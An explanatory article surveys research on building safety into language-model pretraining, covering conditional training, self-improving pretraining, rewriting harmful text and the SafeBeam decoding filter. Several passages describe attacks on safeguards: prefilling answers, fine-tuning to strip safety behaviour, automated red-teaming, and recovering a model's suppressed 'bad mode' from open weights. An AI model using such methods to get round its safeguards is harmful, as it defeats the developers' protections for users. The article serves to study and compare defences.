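# Building safety into the architecture and pretraining of frontier AI models

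## What is fixed before post-training, and how safety and cost are measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text called its corpus. Shorter stages then turn it into an assistant, and most safety training happens in these later stages, where developers teach the model to decline dangerous requests. Some researchers try to make the model safer earlier, by changing the corpus, what the model is trained to predict, or the design of the network.

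### From text to a trained model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the opening "The capital of France is", the model computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows in the corpus. The penalty, or loss, for a passage of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on is

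$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of one half incurs a loss of 0.69 on that token; at one in a hundred the loss would be 4.6. After each batch of text an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so as to lower the loss. Nothing in the sum tells good text from bad. A correct prediction in a poisoner's manual lowers the loss exactly as much as one in a first-aid guide.

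Most leading models use a network design called the transformer, a stack of layers that all have the same structure. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the workings of such networks, write one layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

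$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The attention block, Attn, carries information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the other token's value the block adds to the first token's vector. In "the nurse lost her keys", for example, the vector for "her" can take in information from "nurse". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, handles each position separately. It expands the vector into a much wider one, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back. Much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen in the MLPs. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

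In this design, no subject has its own separate part of the network. Barez and colleagues note that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which is probably one reason it is so hard to remove a subject from a trained network.

The Allen Institute for AI has published nearly everything about how it trains its models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages and their sizes. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, the same kind of training on selected documents, added 100 billion tokens heavy in code, mathematics and question answering, and another short stage prepared the model for long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had no training as an assistant. Post-training then had three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, preference tuning trains it to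 favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards good outputs, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), all of this post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining figure.

"Midtraining" is the least precisely defined of these terms. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase that mixes specialised data with general text and is smaller than pretraining but larger than what follows. The Olmo 3 midtraining mix included instructions and worked reasoning, which one might expect in post-training.

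### What is hard to change later

By the time post-training begins, the developers have settled the corpus, the objective (what the network practises predicting) and the network design. The weights carry the effects of all three. Deleting a document from the corpus afterwards does nothing to the weights it has already shaped, and weights from one network design will not in general work in another. To find out whether a different design would do better than Olmo 3's, the developers of *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) pretrained a new model of 7 billion parameters from the beginning, keeping the other settings as close to the original as they could. (Parameters are the learned numbers in a network, mostly weights.)

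Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips and cost roughly $2.75 million. Base training took about 47 of those days and post-training took nine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that pretraining at leading companies takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the report, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Olmo 3's split between base training and post-training may therefore not hold at the frontier.

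"Fixed" is a slight exaggeration. Midtraining can still add material, and after midtraining the Olmo Hybrid developers tried removing the component that encodes token positions. But these changes adjust a network that has already done nearly all of its learning.

### The case for acting early

The main argument is that post-training often changes what a model does without removing its underlying representations. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as a routing problem, in which post-training connects a base model's existing representations of harmful content to a refusal instead of an answer. Fine-tuning on even harmless data can break this connection, but a few safety examples restored refusals. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-like phrase could also halve the rate of unsafe answers without changing the weights. Since the phrase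 adds nothing to the model, whatever the refusals depended on must already have been there.

How far this generalises is uncertain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, finds the evidence consistent with shallow post-training in selected models and settings, but says it does not prove that post-training changes only style. Finding some of the mechanisms behind refusal does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end of training.

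The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can screen requests and close accounts. Once it publishes them, it can do neither, and it cannot recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the governance organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that protection has to come earlier in development, because no later user can reactivate an ability the model never acquired. This is true, but a determined user can still try to teach the model the ability from scratch or supply the missing information in a prompt, and the framework concedes the second point.

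### The case against

Mistakes made before post-training are slow to discover and expensive to undo. Post-training can be repeated, and Ettinger and colleagues ran each of its stages several times with different settings, but a 47-day pretraining run is too long to repeat that way. Teams therefore make most pretraining decisions using small models. On some tests, these models score no better than chance, and their scores differ by less than the noise. If a filter removes useful data, the developers may not find out until the large model is finished.

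Filters also make errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such large collections are expensive to sort and contain many languages, and that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. For example, a virology paper may help both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner. No one has worked out in general which training texts produce which abilities.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) explain that safety material introduced late may be superficial, while material introduced early may hamper a model that has not yet learned the basic structure of language. They also cite earlier work in which models that had never seen harmful content were more likely to comply with harmful requests, apparently because they could not recognise them. Earlier intervention therefore cannot be assumed to be safer without separate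 evidence.

### Able to, or inclined to

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws roughly this distinction. Being able to find an exploitable flaw in software is a capability. If a model tends to answer as if it were an expert when it lacks the necessary information, that is a propensity, and even a very knowledgeable model may have it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that, among systems of similar ability, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance.

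Ability and propensity are also measured differently. A model with more ability generally answers more questions correctly. For a propensity, Romero and colleagues give each test question a band of acceptable levels, so a model can fail by having too much or too little of a trait. For example, a model so cautious that it refuses every request is harmless but useless.

Removing virology papers from a corpus is meant to reduce a model's capability to cause harm, while adding stories about well-behaved machines is meant to reduce its propensity to do so. Success at one is little evidence of success at the other, since a model may know how to help a poisoner but not be inclined to, or be willing to help but lack the knowledge.

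### Measuring safety

The commonest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set with which a model complies. Guo and colleagues define it, in effect, as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{judge rates the answer to } x \text{ unsafe}\right]$$

where H is the set of requests and the judge is usually another language model. Fifteen unsafe answers to 300 requests make 5 per cent. The figure depends on the requests, on the judge and on how hard the attacker works, so rates from different studies are seldom comparable. It also blurs the distinction just drawn, since a model may score low because it refuses or because it has nothing dangerous to offer.

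Plain harmful requests are now a weak test of safety because ordinary post-training handles them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, rank harder tests. An attacker may use an algorithm to search for wording that elicits compliance, or may write the opening of the model's answer ("Sure, here is") and let the model continue. Further training is the hardest attack to withstand. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data, such as school mathematics problems, and can weaken safety behaviour unintentionally. Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to restore a capability or behaviour that the developer removed. A result on resistance to adversarial fine-tuning means little unless it states how much training the attacker used. This is the test that matters most for open-weight models, and Tse and colleagues recommend judging such a model by the most that a well-resourced user could extract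 from its weights.

Studies of removed knowledge use two sets of questions or documents. The forget set represents what the method should remove, and the retain set represents what it should keep. Ideally, the model does no better than guessing on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set. The retain set has to include neighbouring subjects because they are difficult to preserve. If a method removes virology, for example, testing whether the model kept its general biology is much more informative than testing whether it kept its French.

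Work with dangerous material is risky and hard to publish, so many researchers substitute a proxy domain, a harmless subject such as medicine. Li and colleagues go further and invent a world of drugs and outcomes, in which they decide what counts as harmful and control every sentence the model is trained on. Someone still has to show that the result carries over to weapons or hacking, where the knowledge is more scattered.

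### Measuring cost

The capability cost of a safety measure is the performance on ordinary tasks that it sacrifices, or the extra compute that it needs. Many authors call this a "safety tax". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts complexity of implementation, because developers are more likely to adopt methods that fit their existing process. A method may leave every test score unchanged and still need a second model to label trillions of tokens, or it may make the assistant refuse innocent questions. A low attack success rate is therefore an incomplete result unless the cost is reported with it. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and warns against assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

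### What the different kinds of evidence can show

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pretraining run | The effect of one choice, when the models are otherwise alike | Holds for that size and corpus; few groups can afford to repeat a run |
| Scaling study | Whether an effect grows or shrinks across several model sizes | Beyond the largest model it is extrapolation |
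| Attack test | That a defence fails | A defence that holds has survived only the attacks tried |
| Formal analysis | What must be true of any system that meets the assumptions | Real systems may not meet them |
| Theoretical proposal | What a safer design would require | Nobody may be able to build it, or to make it competitive |
| Developer's disclosure | What a company did to a model people actually use | The company chooses what to publish, and outsiders can rarely check |

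The most important reservation about the experiments is the size of the models. Many controlled studies train models of 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, while Z.AI has released an open model with a trillion. Some losses of capability are hard to detect in small models. Of the four versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Sam and colleagues compared, the best solved only 7.4 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, so a safety measure that would badly damage a large model's reasoning could hardly lower the score. Tests on small models can also understate how much an attacker would gain by removing a large model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues point to evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens with scale.

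## Controlled experiments on pretraining with human feedback

The ordinary pretraining loss does not distinguish good text from bad. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares five methods that do, an approach it calls pretraining with human feedback. A scoring function that approximates human preferences rates each piece of the corpus, and the rating changes how the model learns from that piece. Four of the five methods keep the objectionable text, because deleting all of it would deprive the model of useful knowledge and a model can in principle learn from bad text without learning to imitate it.

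"Human feedback" is a loose term here, because automated tools scored the corpus. Human judgement entered only indirectly, through the people who labelled the training data or wrote the rules for those tools. Detoxify, a small neural network trained on online comments that people had labelled, estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. Scrubadub detected personal data by looking for patterns such as e-mail addresses and card numbers, and used a small model to spot names. For code, pycodestyle counted departures from PEP 8, the Python style guide.

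### Six objectives and two sentences

A document x is a sequence of segments x¹, x² and so on, which are sentences or, for code, lines. The reward R of a segment is the negative of its score. For example, two sentences with toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.60 have rewards of −0.02 and −0.60. If the developers set the toxicity limit at 0.1, the reward threshold is t = −0.1. Training tries to maximize the quantity in each formula below, so it has the opposite sign to a loss.

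Ordinary pretraining, or maximum likelihood estimation, uses the sum from the previous section, written here by segment:

$$J_{\text{MLE}}(x) = \sum_i \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

Both sentences count in full.

**Filtering** uses the same formula but drops any document whose average reward is too low:

$$J_{\text{filter}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log p_\theta(x) & \text{if the mean of } R(x^i) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

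If the two sentences make up one document, its average toxicity is 0.31, and filtering removes the harmless sentence along with the toxic one. Korbak and colleagues repeated the remaining documents to keep the amount of training equal.

**Conditional training** keeps everything and adds a control token cⁱ before each segment, one token for good (R at or above t) and another for bad:

$$J_{\text{cond}}(x) = \log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots)$$

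The model trains on sentences labelled good and bad with full weight, but it learns to associate the bad ones with a bad token placed before them. When someone uses the model, the software puts the good token first and prevents the model from producing the bad one. Earlier researchers had labelled whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each segment worked much better. They also left 1 per cent of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's performance on ordinary text.

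**Unlikelihood training** raises the probability of good segments and lowers that of bad ones, token by token:

$$J_{\text{UL}}(x) = \sum_{R(x^i) > t} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{R(x^i) \le t} \sum_j \log\left(1 - p_\theta(x^i_j \mid \ldots)\right)$$

Here xⁱⱼ is the j-th token of segment i, the dots stand for all the text before it, and α sets the strength of the second part. With α at 1, a token in the toxic sentence contributes log 0.1, or −2.3, if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, but only −0.1 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The penalty applies to every word of the sentence, including "the" and "you".

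**Reward-weighted regression** multiplies each segment's term by a weight that depends on its reward:

$$J_{\text{RWR}}(x) = \sum_i \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \, \exp\left(R(x^i)/\beta\right)$$

With β at 0.5, the weights are 0.96 and 0.30, so the model still learns the toxic sentence, at about a third of the strength. The toxicity runs used a β of 1, which gives weights of 0.98 and 0.55, so the model learns the toxic sentence at just over half the strength.

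**Advantage-weighted regression** compares the reward with an estimate V of the reward to expect at that point in the text. The difference, A = R − V, is the advantage:

$$J_{\text{AWR}}(x) = \alpha \sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(x^i_j \mid \ldots) \, \exp\left(A(x^i_j)/\beta\right) - (1-\alpha) \sum_{i,j} \left(V(x^i_j) - R(x^i)\right)^2$$

The second sum trains the estimate V, which comes from a small extra output on the same network. If V is −0.31 for both sentences and β is 0.5, the weights are 1.79 and 0.56, in the same proportion as before. The method differs from reward weighting only when V varies with the context. In the middle of an angry argument, V might be −0.5, and the toxic sentence would have a weight of 0.82 instead of 0.56 because it is only slightly worse than expected.

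### Results on small models

The models had 124 million parameters and the same design as the smallest GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Each was trained on 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the amount that makes the best use of computing power at that size. The text for the toxicity and personal-data tasks came from the Pile, an open collection of documents, and the code came from 1.5 million Python files.

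Each finished model generated 4,096 short texts without a prompt, except that conditionally trained models were given the good token. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. The score for conditional training was still falling when training ended. Filtering came first or second on all three tasks and beat conditional training on code style. The two weighting methods improved only slightly on ordinary pretraining. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but poorly on the other two tasks.

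To estimate the cost to general ability, Korbak and colleagues measured each model's distance from GPT-3, a far larger OpenAI model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, estimated from N texts that GPT-3 wrote (again 4,096):

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_n)}{p_\theta(x_n)}$$

A low value means that the small model assigns GPT-3's texts nearly as much probability as GPT-3 does. (For code, the reference was Codex, a related model.) Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is crude, because it favours any model trained the way GPT-3 was and penalises harmless differences. On toxicity, conditional training had both the lowest score and the smallest distance of the five methods. It was also the only method that no other method beat on both measures on any task. Filtering increased the distance most on personal data and code.

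A second test fine-tuned each model on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. The table gives average scores.

| Objective | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

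A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so reward weighting on toxicity destroyed most of the benefit of pretraining. For conditional training, the differences are about the size of the variation between repeated runs. But GLUE replaces the model's text output with a classifier, so it measures what the network has learned from the whole corpus and little of how capable the model is when it writes after the good token. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, does measure that capability, because the model has to write working code after the good token. On HumanEval, the feedback methods fell further behind ordinary pretraining than on GLUE, and conditional training was no longer the best of them.

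The most informative safety test was automated red-teaming, in which one model looks for prompts that make another misbehave. The target model answered each prompt in a pool of hostile prompts 512 times, and the scorer rated the answers. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, then received four of the more successful prompts as examples and wrote 20 new ones for the pool. After ten rounds, models pretrained with conditional training still had average scores for toxicity and personal data up to ten times lower than those of models pretrained the ordinary way. But scores kept rising for every method, with no sign of levelling off.

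Conditional training made bad output rarer, but it did not reliably limit how bad the output could get under the worst prompts. On toxicity, the most effective prompt drew answers with an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the conditional model and 0.008 from the unlikelihood model. On personal data, the conditional model did worse than the ordinary one. The best attack on it, a list of e-mail addresses, scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the best attack on the ordinary model.

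### Early feedback against late feedback

Korbak and colleagues found that feedback worked better throughout pretraining than when it was added late. They took ordinary models that were 50 or 90 per cent trained and used feedback only for the remainder. On the personal-data task, where lower scores are better, conditional training throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for feedback in the last half and 0.0023 for feedback in the last tenth. Under red-teaming on the same task, the model with feedback throughout took ten rounds to become as bad as a late-feedback model was after one. Even the last tenth of training is far more than fine-tuning typically used at the time, which was between 0.1 and 1.6 per cent as many tokens as pretraining.

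The proposed explanation, the Fresh Start Hypothesis, is that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. The evidence for it is weak. In this comparison, the models with earlier feedback also had more of it, so the results do not show whether timing or amount made the difference. The late-feedback models were also at a disadvantage because conditional training adds two tokens that an ordinary model has never seen. Performance dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens after these were introduced, nearly a third of the shorter fine-tuning run. The other evidence is that large models tend to retain their training data while learning something new, and larger models retain more. But those studies did not train the models to forget. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, the usual method of late feedback, but got poor results and left it out of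 the comparison.

Sam and colleagues later found that introducing safety material earlier in pretraining is not always better. They trained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced a package of safety material at the start, after 20 per cent of training, after 60 per cent or never. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were usually the safest. Starting at the beginning was best only with a search procedure that avoids text likely to lead to a harmfulness tag. This does not refute the Fresh Start Hypothesis, because the models that started late had been trained only on safe text until then and had little bad behaviour to unlearn. A proper test would give the same amount of feedback at different times to models trained on the same bad text.

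### The bad mode

A conditionally trained model is trained on toxic text as fully as on other text, and it tends to write such text if someone puts the bad token first. In the previous section's terms, the method changes propensity but not capability. Before release, a developer can delete the bad token and its vector in the weights, or block the corresponding direction in the network's internal activity. This should stop anyone from requesting the bad mode directly if the weights stay on a company's servers. It is a weak defence for open weights, because a user would only need to recover one vector or fine-tune the model on a little toxic text. Even without the token, an attacker can write a prompt that invites a toxic answer, as in the red-teaming.

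The bad label also covered nearly all ordinary prose. In the toxicity runs, the threshold was a toxicity score of 0.00056, and only about the safest 5 per cent of sentences got the good token. Both sentences in the worked example would have counted as bad. Given the good token, the model therefore learned to produce something like the least toxic 5 per cent of the Pile, which makes the 13-fold drop in toxicity less surprising. The conditional model's texts were somewhat less varied than the ordinary model's, but the experiments did not systematically compare what the model can do in the two modes, so it is unclear how much is lost in the good mode.

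### Errors in the scorer

Detoxify both labelled the training corpus and scored the finished model. If it fails to detect some kind of abuse, the conditional model can learn to treat that abuse as good text, and the evaluation won't detect it either.

Such errors may be common. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which adds written reflections to training documents, includes an audit of a newer safety classifier. Of 975 documents that the classifier rated as severely harmful, 2.7 per cent were severely harmful and 61 per cent were benign. Typical mistakes were safety data sheets, source code and domain ownership records. Filtering would remove such documents from training altogether. These errors do less damage in conditional training because the model still learns what the documents contain, though it may be less likely to write anything similar in its good mode.

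Exploiting errors in the scorer is less of a concern in conditional training than in reinforcement learning, because conditional training uses scores for text that people wrote before training began and doesn't search for new text that the scorer would misjudge.

### Larger models

A model with a trillion parameters is about 8,000 times the size of the ones in this experiment. Google used control tokens against toxicity in PaLM 2, its main language model of 2023, and Korbak and colleagues mention good results from labelling only a fraction of the data. But *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus, notes that Google described the method in too little detail for others to learn much from it. In *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, Rallio (2023) announced tagged models with 3, 7 and 20 billion parameters from the open-data organisation LAION. These were existing base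 models given some further training on tagged text, which is closer to midtraining than pretraining, and the only evidence of control was a toy example with a helpful and an unhelpful chatbot.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) provided a better test in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, although their main aim was efficiency. They trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with each document's web domain placed before its text. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. They then repeated Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test on the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Average toxicity was several times lower when the text began with Wikipedia's address than in ordinary use. The labels take no extra work to produce, because most web corpora already include the addresses.

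A model trained only on labelled text, however, did much worse without a label, falling from 42.7 to 28.8 per cent on a set of difficult science questions. Gao and colleagues solved this by leaving the labels out for the last 10 per cent of training. Labels can also reduce performance, as beginning a prompt with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, lowered scores on general-knowledge questions. A web address is also a rough guide to harm, since it applies to a whole site rather than to individual sentences.

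Li and colleagues still labelled segments but moved the label to the end, so that a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained to judge what it had just read or written. They report lower attack success rates than with ordinary pretraining.

The most ambitious successor to conditional training so far appeared in November 2026. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, begin with a simple account of why prompts can change a model's behaviour. Let k be the kind of text, say an encyclopedia article or a forum post, h the text so far and w the next token. An ordinary model has to guess k from h:

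$$P(w \mid h) = \sum_k P(k \mid h)\, P(w \mid h, k)$$

Whoever writes the prompt therefore influences the model's estimate of k, P(k | h). Control tokens make this estimate unnecessary by giving the model k directly, but they appear in the same sequence as the user's text, which may counteract them. Castillo and colleagues put k in a separate part of the network that the main model can read from and the text cannot alter. Instead of good and bad, they use 844 units of meaning derived from another model's internal activity, so developers don't have to decide before pretraining which behaviours they will want to control.

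Their main model has 3 billion parameters. In the tests, the developers steered it towards a concept, and an attacker added text to the prompt to suppress that concept. Against an attacker who saw only the replies, the model kept 88 to 92 per cent of its steering. Two stronger models of similar size, steered by instructions in the prompt, kept 26 and 19 per cent. A fairer comparison is with an older model that Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned to follow steering instructions, which kept 73 to 85 per cent. The difference was much larger when the attacker could optimise the input mathematically, at 81 per cent against 33 to 42 per cent. The separate channel also did better in a comparison at 400 million parameters with the same data and training recipe. But an attack that wrote directly into the network's internal vectors removed most of the steering, so the method does not protect models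 with open weights.

These experiments test control, mostly over concepts that are not about safety. Labelling also took more compute than Korbak and colleagues had expected when they argued that a small scorer would add little. Castillo and colleagues labelled their text with a model of 4 billion parameters, larger than the one they were training. Labelling took only 5 to 10 per cent of the compute because they reused the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. They estimate that labelling a corpus used only once would add about half the compute of pretraining. The finished model scored 35.0 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 38.6 for the older model, and they attribute the loss to the repeated data.

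None of these projects repeats the comparison of all five objectives with larger models. Their results make it likely that labels still steer models with a few billion parameters, but they don't show whether conditional training is still the best of the five at that size.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

In all the methods so far, the model learns from text that already exists. Self-Improving Pretraining, which researchers at Meta introduced in January 2026, also trains it on its own attempts. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, use a strong finished model to supervise the training of a new one:

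1. Software cuts the corpus into chunks of 128 tokens. At each step one chunk is the suffix, and the text before it is the prefix.
2. A rewriter copies the suffix if it is safe and writes a safe replacement if it is not. The prefix stays as it was, so the new model practises getting from an ugly beginning to an acceptable continuation.
3. The new model writes its own continuations of the prefix, up to 16 of them.
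4. A judge rates the candidates, which can include the original suffix, the rewrite and the model's attempts. It rates safety one text at a time and quality in pairs.
5. The training algorithm makes the best candidate more probable. In the version that worked best, online direct preference optimisation, it also makes the worst one less probable.

At first the model's own attempts are poor, and the judge usually picks the original or the rewrite. Later it picks the model's attempts more and more often.

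Most of the experiments continued training an existing model with 1.4 billion parameters. For safety, both the rewriter and the judge were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For factuality, there was no rewriter, and the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. Training for safety raised the average safety score from 76.9 to 91.1, while ordinary training on the same text lowered it to 75.5. A separate run raised the factuality score from 42.3 to 57.6. General ability improved slightly in both. Training for one goal did not achieve the other, so a developer who wants both has to reward both. The weakest result was on plainly unsafe requests, where the share of safe responses rose only from 39.5 to 49.0 per cent.

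Ordinary training on the rewritten suffixes, with no judge and no attempts by the model, reached a safety score of 86.5, about two thirds of the gain achieved with reinforcement learning. In models trained from scratch, rewrites alone produced nearly all of the gain, scoring 96.7, compared with 85.2 for ordinary pretraining and 97.5 for the best version with a judge. There, the judge mainly improved the quality of the writing. Against the existing 1.4-billion-parameter model, the judged version won 32.4 per cent of comparisons on ordinary text, while the version trained on rewrites alone won 1.6 per cent. Rewrites are not essential either, since the continued-training run with the best safety score used only the original suffix and 16 attempts by the model as candidates.

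A high safety score can be misleading. In one failed variant, Tan and colleagues trained a model on its own single attempts without a judge, and it collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols. Its safety score was 99.5, the highest of all. Combining safety with quality in the reward guards against this failure, but the method still depends on the judge. In the factuality experiment, the same model served as judge during training and in most of the final tests. The gains were smaller on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions that needs no judge. Scores there rose from 22.4 to 27.7 on one version and from 35.9 to 42.5 on the other.

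Like most of the methods in this section, this one acts on propensity. Tan and colleagues are not sure that more safety is always desirable, because someone writing a film script, for example, needs realistic dialogue for villains. They suggest training the model to produce both safe and unsafe text and using control tokens to switch between them, which would bring back the bad mode and its difficulties.

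The researchers also acknowledge that the method is slow. The main runs used 64 GPUs for 2,000 steps. For every prefix, the model wrote 16 continuations, giving the judge 120 pairs to compare. When they tried to save time by comparing each continuation with a single reference text instead, the safety score fell from 91.1 to 89.0 and the win rate for quality on ordinary text fell from 73.6 to 59.6. Generating fewer continuations per prefix also gave worse results. They argue that developers may run out of new text before they run out of computing power, and that using more computation on each passage could then be the better choice.

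## Controlled experiments on rewriting and labelling harmful text

Conditional training keeps harmful text in the corpus and labels it. Developers can also have another model rewrite the text, so that the new model learns about the subject from a safer account. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined rewriting with labels, synthetic refusals and moral lessons. They used the resulting corpus to train SafeLM, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens. SafeLM's architecture and starting corpus came from SmolLM2, a family of small open models.

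### Scoring and rewriting

Every web document first gets a safety score from 0 to 5, based only on its worst feature. Mild swearing scores 1, and medical or financial advice without a disclaimer scores 2. Stereotypes and non-graphic sexual content score 3, slurs and conspiracy theories score 4, and hate speech or instructions for illegal acts score 5.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of documents as a reference. Two cheaper scorers then rated the corpus, and each document received the higher of their two scores. Taking the higher score catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. One model that Maini and colleagues tried and rejected mistakenly gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation, because the writer had jokingly described the sun as a massive glowing ball.

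Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, rewrote the text that scored 1 to 3. It produced over 100 billion tokens of podcast scripts, textbook chapters, conversations between parents and children, and similar text, mostly aimed at middle-school pupils. Its instructions were to keep every idea, explain why sensitive ideas are sensitive, and make each sentence harmless even out of context.

Rewriting can still lose facts. One original text, a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, noted that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about "a postcard from a long time ago" and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history. The printed part of the conversation omits the town, the year and the souvenirs, and mentions trees, which the caption did not.

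Maini and colleagues used text that scored 4 or 5 as the basis for invented dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and explains why. Llama then turned these dialogues into articles like those on educational websites. They call these articles moral education. Tan and colleagues object to rewriting whole documents because the model then gets no practice in responding safely to unsafe text. The refusal dialogues provide some of this practice, since each contains a harmful request.

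### Harmfulness tags and Safe Beam Search

The last change to the corpus is a harmfulness tag, a special token that the software inserts into unsafe passages at random positions amounting to 5 per cent of their length. Safe passages never contain it. Rates of 3 and 10 per cent gave worse results. Unlike the labels in conditional training, a randomly placed tag gives no way to request safe text, but it makes the model estimate continually whether the text is unsafe. If y is the text so far, a well-trained model should give the tag a probability of roughly

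$$p(\text{tag} \mid y) \approx 0.05 \times P(\text{unsafe} \mid y)$$

This is only approximate, because a model can also learn that a long passage without tags is probably safe.

Safe Beam Search, or SafeBeam, uses this estimate while the model is writing. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers at once and repeatedly extends the most probable ones. SafeBeam adds a filter:

1. The software extends each partial answer with several likely next tokens, producing a set of candidates.
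2. For each candidate, the model computes the probability that the tag would come next.
3. The software discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. It keeps the most probable of the remaining candidates (ten, in the tests) and starts again.

Suppose four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.001, 0.002, 0.030 and 0.040. SafeBeam discards the last two, however fluent they are. But if all four lie between 0.030 and 0.045, it still keeps two, although all are probably unsafe. The filter only compares candidates with one another and has no fixed limit, so it cannot guarantee a safe answer. It also discards half of the candidates when all are harmless. Generation is slower because the model has to process every candidate, not only the ones it keeps.

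### The ablation

Maini and colleagues trained models with progressively more safety measures to find out which ones mattered. All the models then had similar instruction tuning, including safety examples, which reduced their attack success rates to low levels. Differences between the models appeared after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives average attack success rates on four standard sets of harmful requests after that fine-tuning.

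| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these, with tags and SafeBeam | about 8% |

In the abstract of the published version, Maini and colleagues report a reduction from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. The changes to the text account for 19 of these 30 points. The rest came with the tags and SafeBeam together, so the table does not show what the tags would achieve with ordinary decoding. The 8.4 per cent figure therefore applies only to the model run with SafeBeam, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

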